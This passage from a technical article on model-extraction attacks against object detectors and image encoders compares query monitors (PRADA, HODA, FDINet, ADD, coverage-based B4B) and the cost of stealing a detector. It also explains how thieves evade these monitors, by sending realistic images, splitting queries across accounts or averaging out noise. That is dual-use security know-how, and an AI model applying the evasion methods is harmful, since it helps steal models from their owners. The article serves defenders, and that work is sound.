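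Suppose the missing model, trained without the victim, scored 0.42. Its relative mAP would be 66%, compared with 71% for the copy at 0.457, so the victim would have contributed five points. If the missing model scored 0.30, the victim would have contributed far more. The published figures don't show which score is closer to the real one.

Koda and Morikawa (2024) tested a way of marking stolen detectors in *Bounding-box Watermarking*. They trained some models on a victim's unaltered answers and others on the same photographs with labels drawn by people. On VOC photographs, both groups drew boxes of nearly the same size as the victim's, so close agreement on box size is not in itself evidence of theft.

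On CityPersons, a collection of street photographs, the copies typically drew boxes 6% larger in area than the victim's for one cluster of objects, mostly people in dark surroundings, and 1% larger for other objects. The models trained on human labels showed no such difference. So learning from the victim had affected the copies' boxes, although they didn't match the victim's exactly.

### Measuring faithfulness as well as accuracy

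Research on attacks has usually focused on classifiers, and it offers better measures than a single ratio. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) covers 97 papers that propose ways to copy a model's behaviour. Of these, 47 concern image classifiers, and the survey describes work on other kinds of model as "rather scattered". Besides accuracy and fidelity, it lists transferability, which is how often an adversarial image that fools the copy also fools the victim.

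Relative mAP only compares the accuracy of two models. An owner worried about attackers using the detector to label data for free can use it. The likely attacker of a security camera detector wants to prepare adversarial images, so its owner needs the other two measures. An owner can estimate fidelity by scoring the copy against the victim's predicted boxes instead of human-drawn ones.

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber studied fidelity on three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, running 180 attack configurations against each. Copies reproduced the victim's correct answers much better than its mistakes, so the victim's accuracy limited how faithful a copy could be. If this carries over to detectors, a copy of a weak detector can have high relative mAP but low fidelity, and the table understates the exposure of an excellent detector.

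The same study found that attacks worked better when the thief's images were more complex than the victim's training data, and generally worse when they were simpler. Li and colleagues chose VOC and BDD-100K for the thief partly because they had fewer classes and lower image quality than the victims' data. A thief with a richer image collection might do better than MEAOD did, though the evidence for this comes from small images in ten classes.

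Attacks are also hard to rank. Oliynyk and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the attacks on classifiers were tested under conditions similar enough to compare. They recommend comparing attacks only when the thief has the same knowledge of the data, outputs and architecture, and a similar query budget. They also say that earlier work overlooked pre-trained weights, which most modern training starts from and which may already contain much of what the thief wants.

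SODM's 0.93 and MEAOD's 65% to 85% fail this test because the victims, test images and budgets all differ. SODM's victim was also pre-trained on COCO before it was trained on 5,717 VOC photographs, and Zhang and colleagues don't state whether the copies were pre-trained too. In their results, Knockoff Nets, a classifier attack that queries the victim with public photographs, reached only 27% of the victim's mAP50 with 35,780 queries, while random photographs gave Li and colleagues at least 55% with 10,000. The low figure probably comes from unsuitable photographs or training settings rather than from a limit of the method.

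### What a thief can have for nothing

An attacker who wants to detect common objects may not need to steal a model, because all 20 VOC classes are among the 80 in COCO, and anyone can download detectors trained on COCO. Zhang and colleagues prepared misleading pictures with a publicly available Mask R-CNN from the PyTorch library. The library's standard version of that model already recognises the classes that SODM targeted.

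Open-vocabulary detectors broaden this option because they take class names as text and return boxes for them, without the user having to train on those classes. Grounding DINO and YOLO-World are two examples with downloadable weights. An attacker can run one of them over the photos and train a small detector on the boxes, which is the same procedure as stealing a detector except that the boxes come from a downloaded model instead of the victim's.

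A free detector is therefore a useful second baseline. If the free detector scores 0.50 on the owner's test images and a stolen copy scores 0.52, the thief has gained very little. Free detectors are likely to do well on cars and people and badly on classes that depend on specialist knowledge, such as a particular type of weld defect. The owner can measure this for every class in an afternoon.

The attacks above all date from 2022 and 2023, and published attempts to copy newer designs are hard to find. Security research on transformer-based detectors seems to concentrate on fooling them, as in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, 2025). But MEAOD and SODM should in principle work on these detectors too, because they need only the boxes, classes and confidence scores that a detector's service usually returns.

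### Putting a price on the theft

At the 2018 prices that Orekondy and colleagues gave, 10,000 queries cost $10 to $20. An owner should use their own price per image instead. The thief could also pay people to draw the boxes, at a cost that depends on the number of objects and the skill required.

The table below shows this calculation for three detectors. The box counts for street scenes and everyday photographs are based on Wu and colleagues' counts in the previous section. The other inputs, including the single defect per X-ray, are illustrative assumptions.

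| | Street scenes | Everyday photographs | X-rays of welds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes in 10,000 images | 186,000 | 25,500 | 10,000 |
| Time to draw one box | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Hourly pay | $10 | $10 | $60 |
| Cost of labelling | about $5,200 | about $710 | $20,000 |
| Labelling cost per image | $0.52 | $0.07 | $2.00 |

Even for everyday photographs, labelling costs at least 35 times as much as the queries. To remove a thief's savings, the owner would have to charge about 7 cents per image, or about 52 cents for street scenes, which few customers would pay. Raising the price is therefore unlikely to protect a detector whose customers send large numbers of images.

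These figures are upper limits on what the thief saves, because the victim's answers contain mistakes that careful human labels would not. They also leave out other costs, such as collecting images and training the copy. In Li and colleagues' example, the thief collected 93,690 driving photographs, more than the 60,655 used to train the victim. Training the copy took about 28 hours on two graphics cards, compared with 81 to 127 hours for the victims. For weld X-rays, the images themselves may be the largest expense, and a thief who has none can't get the $20,000 saving.

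The owner can estimate how good a copy would be by attacking their own detector. Random public photographs are a sensible start, since they produced most of MEAOD's result and need no special method. The owner sends 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 of them through the service exactly as a customer would, and trains a substitute on each set of answers, starting from public pre-trained weights. The smallest set is worth including because small thefts can fail. One of Koda and Morikawa's copies, a Faster R-CNN trained on answers to 450 street photographs, had a mAP50 of 0.12.

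The owner then trains the same design on the same photographs with human labels, if they exist, and with labels from a free detector. The thief's gain from the service is the difference between the stolen copy and the better of these two models, counting only those the thief could realistically build. This difference is worth calculating for each class, because an average can hide one valuable class that the thief has copied almost perfectly. If the difference is small for every class, the owner may not need a monitor, and a contract clause may be enough.

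If the difference is large, you cannot identify the thief by counting queries. A customer with one camera who sends a frame every second passes 10,000 images in under three hours, while a thief who sends one image a minute takes about a week to send that many. A daily limit low enough to stop the thief would cut off the camera within half an hour.

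## Query monitors built for classifiers, and what happens on detectors

Query counts can't distinguish a thief from a busy camera, so a monitor has to examine the images themselves. Researchers have published many such monitors, almost all for classifiers. Each measures one way a thief's images should differ from a customer's, and misses a thief whose images don't differ in that way.

### Distances between an account's own images

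*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the first query monitors for deep networks. Thieves at the time usually started with a handful of real images. In an attack by Papernot and colleagues, the thief sends these images to the victim, trains a rough substitute on the answers and uses it to make an altered copy of every image. The thief then sends the copies, retrains the substitute and repeats the process, doubling the collection each round. To alter an image, the thief moves every colour value up or down by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 of these values, so each copy is at a Euclidean distance of about 5.5 from its original (0.1 × √3,072).

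PRADA looks for regularities of this kind. For each new image x_i, it computes the distance to the nearest earlier image from the same account:

d_i = min_{j<i} ‖x_i − x_j‖

The distances between a customer's unrelated images should roughly follow a bell curve. PRADA checks this with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

W = (Σ_k a_k d_(k))² / Σ_i (d_i − d̄)²

where d_(k) are the distances in ascending order, d̄ is their mean and the a_k are fixed coefficients from statistical tables. W is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes. The monitor flags an account when W falls below a threshold.

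Suppose six images from a customer give distances of 8, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12. W is then 0.98. If a thief sends two new photographs and four altered copies, the distances might be 10, 11 and four values of 5.5, and W drops to 0.68. A threshold of 0.95 separates the two accounts. In practice the monitor needs hundreds of queries, because six distances are too few to judge the shape of a distribution.

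PRADA, the monitor built by Juuti and colleagues, caught every previously published extraction attack with no false positives. They noted that those attackers had no large set of natural images, and the result depends on that. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) tested PRADA against Knockoff Nets, an attack that sends unaltered public photographs. After 500 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, PRADA caught 94% to 97% of the accounts that sent altered copies of images, but at most 4.4% of those that sent public photographs.

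SODM might trip PRADA because it sends several near-identical versions of each picture. MEAOD and a thief who sends random photographs probably would not. A camera that sends one frame per second might also trip it, because the distances between frames in long, nearly identical runs may not follow a bell curve. PRADA also has to store most of the images that each account sends. At 640 × 640 pixels, 10,000 uncompressed images take up about 12 gigabytes.

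### Unfamiliar images

Kariyappa and Qureshi's 2020 defence uses an out-of-distribution detector to compare each image with the model's training data instead of with the account's earlier queries. The owner trains this detector on examples of images that a thief might send. The defence alters the answers to suspicious images, as a later section describes.

*Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how this defence affected the accuracy of classifiers copied with Knockoff Nets. A copied flower classifier fell from 82% to 27%, but a copied CIFAR-10 classifier fell only from 87% to 77%. A copied CIFAR-100 classifier scored 51% with the defence and 49% without it. The defended and undefended figures probably come from separate experiments, which would explain why the CIFAR-100 copy scored higher with the defence.

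Judging images one at a time has a basic weakness because some customers send odd pictures and some thieves send normal ones. Mei and colleagues measured this using the classifier's confidence as a simpler test of familiarity. They paired thieves' images with honest ones and counted how often the thief's image got the more suspicious score, where guessing would give 50%. For a CIFAR-10 victim, the figure was 89% when the thief sent CIFAR-100 images and the honest images came from the CIFAR-10 test set. It fell to 77% when the honest images came from STL-10, a dataset that shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

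### Images that the model finds hard

HODA, the monitor that Sadeghzadeh and colleagues propose, evaluates images from one account as a batch. The owner saves copies of the classifier at several points during training and runs every query through all of them. An image's hardness is the index of the first copy after which the predicted class no longer changes. With five copies, numbered 0 to 4, an image with the predictions cat, dog, dog, dog, dog has a hardness of 1. If the predictions alternate between cat and dog to the end, the hardness is 4.

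The monitor counts how many of the account's images have each hardness and compares this histogram with one for familiar images, using the Pearson distance (1 minus the correlation between the two histograms). To set the threshold, the owner draws 40,000 random batches of familiar images and takes the largest distance any batch produces. The monitor flags any account whose distance exceeds this threshold. This works against Knockoff Nets because few of a thief's unrelated photographs are easy for the victim, whereas many of a typical customer's images are.

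In the main test, 10,000 simulated customers and, for each attack, 10,000 simulated thieves each sent 100 images to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers. With 11 saved copies, HODA caught every thief in all four attacks and flagged 0.02% of customers. It did equally well against Knockoff Nets on classifiers for 200 bird species and 256 kinds of object.

These customers were unusually easy cases, since each sent a random sample of the classifier's own test images. When Sadeghzadeh and colleagues instead had customers send STL-10 images to the CIFAR-10 classifier, the false-positive rate rose to 5.27%. They report that a looser threshold brings the rate back almost to zero and misses hardly any thieves. When the same STL-10 accounts queried the CIFAR-100 classifier, the monitor flagged all of them. The researchers counted these flags as successes because they assume that only thieves send images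 from outside the training data. In a real service, some of those accounts would belong to paying customers with unusual pictures.

### Distances inside the model

Two more recent monitors compare images by the internal vectors that the model computes for them. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) selects 20 or 100 training images per class that the model classifies with high confidence, to use as reference images. For each query, the monitor measures the distance to every reference image of the predicted class at five layers of the network. A small neural network uses these distances to decide whether the query looks like a thief's, and the monitor averages these decisions over 50 or 500 queries.

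Yao and colleagues tested FDINet against six attacks on classifiers for everyday objects, traffic signs, faces and skin lesions. With batches of 50 queries, it caught between 80% and 100% of the attackers' batches and flagged at most 4.1% of the honest ones. Its worst results were for attackers who sent natural photographs to the CIFAR-10 classifier, which Yao and colleagues attribute to overlap between those photographs and CIFAR-10.

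The test was also easier for the monitor than real use would be. The small network has to be trained on examples of thieves' images, and for three of the four classifiers these came from a different part of the same collection that the simulated thief used. A real owner wouldn't know which collection to choose. The shared source can't explain all of FDINet's success, though, because the two collections differed for the face classifier, and FDINet still caught 84% and 97% of the batches in the two attacks with natural photographs.

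A thief can also alter images so that their internal vectors resemble those of the victim's training images. Yao and colleagues tried this using a public network in place of the victim. On CIFAR-10, the share of Knockoff Nets batches that the monitor caught fell from 80% to 32%, while data-free attacks remained easy to catch.

ADD, the monitor of Mei and colleagues, has no component to train. For each class c, the owner stores the mean μ_c and the covariance matrix Σ_c of the training images' vectors, where the covariance describes how widely and in which directions they spread. The monitor keeps the vectors of an account's last N queries, groups them by predicted class and computes the same quantities, m_c and S_c. It then measures how far apart the two distributions are with the squared Fréchet distance:

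d_c = ‖μ_c − m_c‖² + tr(Σ_c + S_c − 2(Σ_c S_c)^½)

The account's score is Σ_c (n_c / N) d_c, where n_c is the number of its queries in class c. A high score means the images are unlike the training data.

If the vectors had only one component, d_c would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose that in the training data cars have a mean of 5, buses have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows three invented accounts, with the mean first and the standard deviation second.

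| Account | Cars | Buses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with unrelated pictures, half in each class | 7.0, 2.0 | 4.0, 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Customer with a car park camera, cars only | 6.0, 0.3 | none | 1.5 |
| Thief with varied street photographs, half in each class | 5.1, 1.0 | 2.1, 0.9 | 0.015 |

For the first thief, the distance is 2² + 1² = 5 for cars and 2² + 0.5² = 4.25 for buses, an average of about 4.6. A threshold of 3 catches this thief without flagging the customer. No threshold catches the second thief without also flagging the customer, because the thief's varied street photographs are closer to the training data than the customer's thousand views of one car park.

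In the researchers' own tests, ADD did better than every monitor they compared it with. When the customers' images came from the classifier's own test set, ADD separated thieves from customers perfectly or almost perfectly for four of five classifiers, using the last 8 to 32 queries. For the fifth, a CIFAR-100 classifier that the thief queried with CIFAR-10 images, ADD needed 256 queries to reach 98% on the pairwise measure. The researchers also simulated customers who sent images from other collections and from as few as three classes, and ADD still scored about 98% or higher. They didn't test a customer whose images within one class all look alike, as images from a fixed camera do.

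ADD needs only 64 kilobytes per account to store a window of 64 vectors, and the whole defence adds less than 5 milliseconds to each answer.

### Why thieves with the right images escape

Mei and colleagues acknowledge that detection is possible only if honest users' queries are generally more similar to the training data than thieves' queries. They defend this assumption by arguing that someone with enough images from the original distribution has no need to steal a model.

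The argument leaves out the cost of labels. A thief with plenty of street photographs still has to pay for bounding boxes, which is a strong reason to steal a detector. The photographs are also the right kind of images to query it with. The same is true for classifiers, though a class label costs less than a set of boxes.

Mei and colleagues tested their defence against a thief who knows about it. They compared two CIFAR-10 thieves, each with 5,000 suitable images. One mixed these with many unrelated images to disguise the theft, and the defence held the copy to 26% accuracy. The other used only the suitable images, and the copy reached 71%, against 94% for the victim. They consider the defence robust because the disguise leaves a thief worse off than using the suitable images alone. A thief who has suitable images therefore has little reason to send anything else.

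### Monitoring the order of the queries

Thesia and Suthar's DiMEx attack, which generates its queries with Stable Diffusion, also avoids looking unfamiliar. The thief searches among the compact codes from which the generator makes its pictures, sending the picture made from each code and recording how evenly the victim spreads its probabilities over the classes. A statistical model then predicts which codes will make the victim's probabilities even more uniform, and the thief tries those next, along with a cluster of slight variations around each.

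The attack loses its advantage as the number of queries grows. On a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only the top class, its copy agreed with the victim on 41.5% of inputs after 2,000 queries, compared with 25.1% for an older method that used a generator starting from noise. After 100,000 queries, the older method was slightly ahead, at 85.2% compared with 83.1%.

The defence published with DiMEx in January 2026 combines two checks. For the first, the owner trains several small models on parts of the training data and flags an image if too few of them agree with the main model's top class. The second measures whether successive queries move in a consistent direction. It computes the step from each image's internal vector to the next and averages the cosine of the angle between consecutive steps. The cosine is 1 when two steps point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.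 A thief whose queries move steadily towards uncertain regions should get a positive average.

On CIFAR-10, the two checks together cut DiMEx's success rate from 84.9% to 21.6%, while PRADA cut it to 61.2%. The drift check alone cut it to 41.2%, and the agreement check alone to 55.4%. Thesia and Suthar tested the defence only against their own attack. They report that accuracy for legitimate users fell by 1.4%, but not how many legitimate accounts the defence flagged.

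They also expect an honest customer to score about 0 on drift, but for unrelated images the cosine between consecutive steps averages about −0.5. Both steps involve the middle image, with opposite signs, so the second step partly undoes the first. The same applies to the random variations inside each DiMEx cluster, so it isn't clear how much of the attack's traffic should drift. An owner who adopts this check should measure the honest score on real customers' traffic, particularly from moving cameras, whose frames change gradually.

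The drift check would probably do little against MEAOD or an attacker who sends random photographs, because both attacks draw on a collection of photographs and can send each batch in any order. The agreement check has a better chance against MEAOD, which prioritizes photographs with ambiguous objects, but a customer whose camera is in fog also sends such photographs.

### Two of these monitors on object detectors

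Li and colleagues adapted both Kariyappa and Qureshi's out-of-distribution detector and HODA to object detectors and compared them with their own coverage monitor. The victims were YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 models, trained on nuImages for driving or on COCO for everyday scenes. Each of the four settings had eight thieves and 20 honest accounts. The thieves used MEAOD or CloudLeak and started from BDD-100K or VOC photographs. The honest accounts sent random samples from KITTI and TuSimple for driving, and from Caltech-101 and LVIS for everyday scenes.

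Accuracy in the table is the share of the 28 accounts that the monitor classified correctly.

| Victim | Out-of-distribution detector: accuracy | False-positive rate | HODA: accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, driving | 39% | 65% | 43% | 70% |
| YOLOv5, driving | 43% | 55% | 46% | 75% |
| YOLOv3, everyday scenes | 57% | 40% | 68% | 45% |
| YOLOv5, everyday scenes | 46% | 50% | 64% | 40% |

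A monitor that never flagged anyone would be 71% accurate, which is better than the out-of-distribution detector or HODA did in any setting. The number of thieves caught can be calculated from the two rates. Over all four settings, the out-of-distribution detector caught 14 of 32 thieves and flagged 42 of 80 honest accounts, so an honest account was slightly more likely to be flagged than a thief. HODA caught 28 thieves and flagged 46 honest accounts, while the coverage monitor caught 30 thieves and flagged four honest accounts.

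The out-of-distribution detector probably failed because the attackers' images resembled the victim's training data. BDD-100K photographs show the same sort of roads and vehicles as nuImages, while some honest accounts sent images less like the training data. In the everyday-scene tests, half of the honest accounts sent images similar to the training data, since LVIS consists of COCO photographs. This may be why false positives were less common in those tests than in the driving tests.

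HODA caught most of the thieves, perhaps because MEAOD and CloudLeak choose photographs that the substitute model is uncertain about. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found that images hard for one classifier tend to be hard for another, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.78. If detectors behave similarly, these attacks also select images that are hard for the victim. The honest accounts' images were apparently hard too, since they came from other collections. A thief who sends random photographs would be harder for HODA to detect, but the comparison didn't include one.

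### How far to trust the comparison

Li and colleagues were testing rivals to their own monitor, and they don't describe how they adapted them, though the choices matter. HODA needs one predicted class per image, but a street photograph may contain 19 objects, so adapting it means deciding whether to measure hardness per image or per object. HODA's usual threshold comes from the model's own data, and customers with KITTI photographs could easily exceed it. A looser threshold might have lowered the 46 false positives, perhaps without missing many thieves, but the published results cover only one threshold.

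Such details can change PRADA's results a lot. Sadeghzadeh et al. and Yao et al. both ran it on CIFAR-10 classifiers with 500 queries per account and nearly the same threshold (0.973 and 0.97). PRADA flagged 0.05% of honest accounts in the first study and 36% in the second.

Better adaptation would still be unlikely to make the out-of-distribution detector effective. A looser threshold would reduce false positives but miss more attackers, and the detector already caught fewer than half of them.

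The comparison doesn't include FDINet, ADD or the defence against DiMEx, and the last two appeared after it. FDINet and ADD measure distance from the training data, so they would probably share the out-of-distribution detector's difficulty catching thieves who send suitable street photographs. They may still work where suitable images are scarce, as with X-rays of welds, because generated or unrelated pictures could stand out.

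Before building a monitor, an owner can check which case applies by comparing the victim model's internal vectors for three sets of images: its training data, a sample of real customers' queries, and the public images a thief would most likely use. If the thief's images lie clearly further from the training data than the customers' do, ADD is a reasonable choice. If they lie closer, the owner needs a signal that doesn't depend on unusual images, such as how much of the feature space an account has covered.

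## Measuring coverage: from decision trees to image encoders

A coverage monitor continually estimates how much of a model each account's queries have covered. It assumes that a customer with one job needs only a small part of the model, while a thief needs most of it. Researchers developed this idea on simpler models before anyone tried it on detectors.

### Coverage of a decision tree

A decision tree puts each input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, which holds the answer. BigML's service also told customers which leaf an input had reached. Tramèr and colleagues used this information to steal trees by finding the conditions that lead to each leaf in turn, a method that requires reaching every leaf.

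Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, designed a monitor that tracks a thief's progress in copying a decision tree. For each account and each leaf, it records the smallest and largest value of every feature among the queries that reached that leaf. These ranges form a box, and since the leaf is also a box, every input within the ranges must belong to that leaf. The recorded box contains exactly the inputs whose answer the account holder can be sure of.

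The volume of the box in leaf l is the product of its side lengths over all features j:

V_l = Π_j (max_lj − min_lj)

The account's score is

score = Σ_c p_c × (Σ_{l in c} V_l) / A_c

where p_c is the share of the training data in class c, the inner sum runs over the leaves of that class, and A_c is the total volume of those leaves.

Suppose a factory checks parts by length (0 to 40 mm) and weight (0 to 20 g). A decision tree with three levels of questions divides this range into eight leaves, each 10 × 10. Five leaves mean "pass" and contain 80% of the training data, and the other three mean "fail". A customer who makes one type of part reaches two "pass" leaves, where their queries span boxes of 8 × 9 and 5 × 6. A thief reaches all eight leaves, with a box of 9 × 9 in each. A more careful thief does the same from two accounts, X and Y.

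| Account | Leaves reached | Area in "pass" leaves (of 500) | Area in "fail" leaves (of 300) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 2 | 102 | 0 | 16% |
| Thief with one account | 8 | 405 | 243 | 81% |
| Account X | 4 | 324 | 0 | 52% |
| Account Y | 4 | 81 | 243 | 29% |
| X and Y together | 8 | 405 | 243 | 81% |

A warning threshold of 60% catches the thief who uses one account but misses X and Y. To catch them, the monitor has to merge their records, taking the lowest minimum and the highest maximum for each leaf, and recalculate the score.

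The owner doesn't know which accounts to merge, and 1,000 accounts form about 166 million groups of three. Rather than check every group, Kesarwani and colleagues use a greedy search. It starts with the highest-scoring account and keeps adding whichever account raises the joint score most until the group has the chosen size. This takes about 3,000 calculations for a group of three, but it can miss the best group.

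The test of the search used ten simulated thieves who attacked the same tree. After 1,000 queries from each, one account scored 28%, three accounts together scored 51% and five scored 69%. All ten accounts belonged to thieves, so the test doesn't show how unrelated customers would score. Five customers like the one in the table, each using a different 16% of the tree, would reach about 80% together. A high joint score is therefore weak evidence unless something else, such as a shared payment card, connects the accounts.

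Kesarwani and colleagues proposed a second measure, which handles features that are categories rather than numbers. The monitor trains its own tree on an account's queries and answers, as the thief could, and tests how well this tree sorts a set of examples from the owner. Suppose the set has 50 passes and 50 fails, which gives an entropy (a measure of how mixed the classes are) of 1 bit. If the account's tree sorts the examples into two groups of 50 and each group is 90% one class, the remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so the account has gained 0.53 bits. If the owner's tree separates the classes perfectly, it gains the full 1 bit, so the account's score is 53%.

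On decision trees trained on public survey, tax and email data, the box measure tracked the accuracy of the thief's copy more closely than the entropy measure did. Early in the attack, the entropy measure was higher than the copy's accuracy, because the thief's search found one leaf at a time and ignored much of what its queries had revealed. An owner might still prefer the entropy measure, since a better thief would use that information, but the monitor must then store every query and keep retraining trees.

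### From leaves to hash buckets

The box measure works poorly when a model has many features. If an account's queries span 90% of a leaf's width on each of two features, the box fills 81% of the leaf. With 37 features, as in the tax data, a box spanning 90% of the width on each feature fills only 2%. Even a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and a neural network has no leaves. Kesarwani and colleagues included neural networks in the later conference version of *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, but for an image model, it is more natural to measure coverage in the model's feature space.

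Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023) measured coverage for encoders in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*. An encoder turns each image into a vector, often of a thousand or more numbers. Companies such as OpenAI and Cohere sell access to encoders, and customers train small classifiers on the vectors for their own tasks. Encoders are easier to steal than classifiers because a vector contains much more information than a class label or a short list of probabilities.

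To measure coverage, the owner divides the feature space into buckets with locality-sensitive hashing. An ordinary hash function scatters similar inputs, while this kind tends to put them in the same bucket. B4B uses random projections. In the usual version, the owner draws 12 random directions and records, for each one, whether the image's vector points towards it or away from it. The 12 results identify one of 2¹², or 4,096, buckets. Two vectors at an angle of θ degrees share a bucket with probability

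(1 − θ/180)¹²

which is 50% at 10 degrees and less than 1% at 60 degrees. An account's coverage is the share of the 4,096 buckets that its images have filled. The owner needs one bit per bucket, or 512 bytes per account. Dubiński and colleagues also considered adding up the distances between all pairs of an account's vectors, but 50,000 queries form 1.25 billion pairs.

Coverage depends heavily on the number of buckets. The researchers tested several bucket counts with images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With 256 buckets, the images filled every bucket after about 50,000 queries, so even simple tasks would look broad. With 16,384, they never filled more than 40%. If buckets are too small, coverage mostly reflects the number of queries, and a customer who sends many looks like a thief. The right number of buckets depends on the model, so an owner has to repeat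 this test.

With 4,096 buckets, coverage clearly separated customers from thieves. Dubiński and colleagues represented customers by small, single-purpose image collections: CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of everyday object), SVHN (house numbers) and FashionMNIST (clothing). After 50,000 queries, each had filled less than 30% of the buckets, and coverage was levelling off. ImageNet queries filled 80% after about 100,000. LAION-5B, a collection of captioned images from the web, also covered a large share, even though the encoder had never trained on it. Coverage identifies both the ImageNet and LAION thieves, whereas a monitor that looks for images unlike the training data would treat them very differently.

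### Noise that grows with coverage

B4B doesn't flag accounts. It adds random noise to every vector it returns, and the noise grows with the account's coverage. If c is the share of buckets filled, the standard deviation of the noise is

σ = λ × (e^(ln(α/λ) × c/β) − 1)

The owner chooses α, the noise level that should make the answers useless, and β, the coverage at which the noise should reach that level. The compression constant λ is small, which keeps the curve flat at low coverage.

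Suppose the owner wants a noise level σ of 5 at 90% coverage and sets λ to one millionth. At c = 0.9, the exponent is ln(5,000,000), so σ is 5. At c = 0.45, the exponent is half as large, so the exponential is the square root of 5,000,000, about 2,236. Multiplying by λ gives a σ of about 0.002, less than a two-thousandth of the noise at 90% coverage.

In the main experiments, Dubiński and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0.8, with the same λ. These settings give the following noise levels.

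| Share of buckets filled | Noise level σ |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.006 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.18 |
| 80% | 1 |

Each additional 13 percentage points of coverage multiplies the noise by about ten. In their tests, classifiers trained on the vectors did no better than guessing once σ reached about 0.5, which these settings produce at 76% coverage. The amount of noise needed depends on the length of the vectors, so for a second encoder, whose vectors were about 1,000 times longer, they raised α to 1,000 to get a similar effect.

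A thief may try to remove the noise by sending the same image many times and averaging the answers. Averaging n answers divides the noise by √n, so reducing σ from 1 to 0.01 takes 10,000 copies of each image. Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *ADAGE*, tested this on graph neural networks, which make predictions about items in a network, such as papers linked by their authors. They used B4B's noise formula but replaced the buckets with communities, or groups of closely connected items. Repeating each query up to 200 times didn't help the thief. Even with 2,000 repeats, or about 450,000 queries instead of 226, the copy's accuracy remained about 14% below that of a copy stolen without the defence. An owner can block this by adding the same noise each time the same image is sent.

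For models that return classes, Xu and colleagues swap the top class with a random one more often as coverage rises. At their settings, the chance of a swap is 1.8% at 30% coverage and 50% at 50% coverage. A customer whose work reaches 40% coverage would get a swapped answer about 12% of the time, which is much harsher than B4B's noise at that coverage.

### Stopping accounts from combining their vectors

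A thief can keep each account's coverage low by splitting the queries between accounts. B4B counters this by changing the vectors differently for each account. The owner can shuffle the numbers, pad the vector with constants, insert constants at random positions, turn the vector into a string of zeros and ones, or apply an affine transformation, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a fixed vector. A customer's classifier learns almost as well from the changed vectors as from the originals, because all of that customer's vectors are changed in the same way. But vectors from different accounts are no longer compatible with each other.

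To combine vectors from two accounts, the thief has to send some of the same images from both and train a model to translate one account's vectors into the other's. These shared queries produce no new training data. For an affine transformation of vectors with 2,048 numbers, 2,049 well-chosen shared images would determine the translation exactly if the answers had no noise. The transformation therefore mainly makes the thief send more queries, and it works best together with the noise.

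Strings of zeros and ones were the hardest to translate, even with 10,000 shared images, but they also reduced customers' accuracy the most. On house numbers, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.4% with the first encoder and from 70.7% to 59.5% with the second. The other transformations that Dubiński and colleagues tested changed accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

A detector's owner has to do without this part of B4B, since boxes are useful only in the coordinates of the customer's own image.

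### What B4B did to customers and thieves

The main victim was a ResNet-50 encoder trained on ImageNet with SimSiam, a method that needs no labels. Each simulated customer sent the encoder a whole image collection and trained a classifier on the vectors it returned. Each thief used the returned vectors to train a copy of the encoder, and Dubiński and colleagues then trained classifiers on the copy's vectors in the same way. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent.

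| User | Defence | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | SVHN | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | none | 90.4 | 95.1 | 75.5 | 91.2 |
| Customer | B4B | 90.2 | 95.1 | 75.0 | 91.7 |
| Thief, 50,000 ImageNet images | none | 65.2 | 64.9 | 63.1 | 88.5 |
| Thief, 50,000 ImageNet images | B4B | 35.7 | 31.5 | 19.7 | 70.0 |
| Thief, 100,000 ImageNet images | none | 68.1 | 63.1 | 61.5 | 89.0 |
| Thief, 100,000 ImageNet images | B4B | 12.0 | 13.9 | 20.0 | 69.6 |
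| Thief, 100,000 LAION images | none | 64.9 | 62.5 | 59.0 | 84.5 |
| Thief, 100,000 LAION images | B4B | 41.0 | 40.7 | 34.4 | 72.9 |
| Thief, 2 accounts × 50,000 | B4B | 39.6 | 38.5 | 23.4 | 77.0 |
| Thief, 3 accounts × 33,300 | B4B | 33.9 | 38.6 | 21.2 | 73.0 |
| Thief, 4 accounts × 25,000 | B4B | 34.0 | 34.5 | 21.2 | 70.7 |
| Thief, 5 accounts × 20,000 | B4B | 32.7 | 32.5 | 29.6 | 70.1 |
| Thief, 6 accounts × 16,700 | B4B | 26.6 | 26.9 | 24.3 | 70.5 |

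Customers lost at most half a percentage point of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a thief using 100,000 ImageNet images got a copy with close to the 10% accuracy of guessing. On SVHN, the copy reached 20%, about what a classifier gets by always answering with the most common digit. Clothing was the exception, where a copy trained on spoiled answers still reached about 70%.

Noise that doesn't depend on coverage can't hurt thieves without also hurting customers. With a fixed σ of 0.1, a customer reached 90.2% on CIFAR-10 and a thief with 50,000 queries reached 64.9%, so neither lost much. With a σ of 10, the customer fell to 65.1% and the thief to 36.3%.

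The thief using LAION images suffered a much smaller drop than the thief using ImageNet images. A real thief is more likely to have a mixed collection of images from the web than the owner's training images, so the LAION rows are the better guide. They still show a drop of more than 20 points on three of the four tasks.

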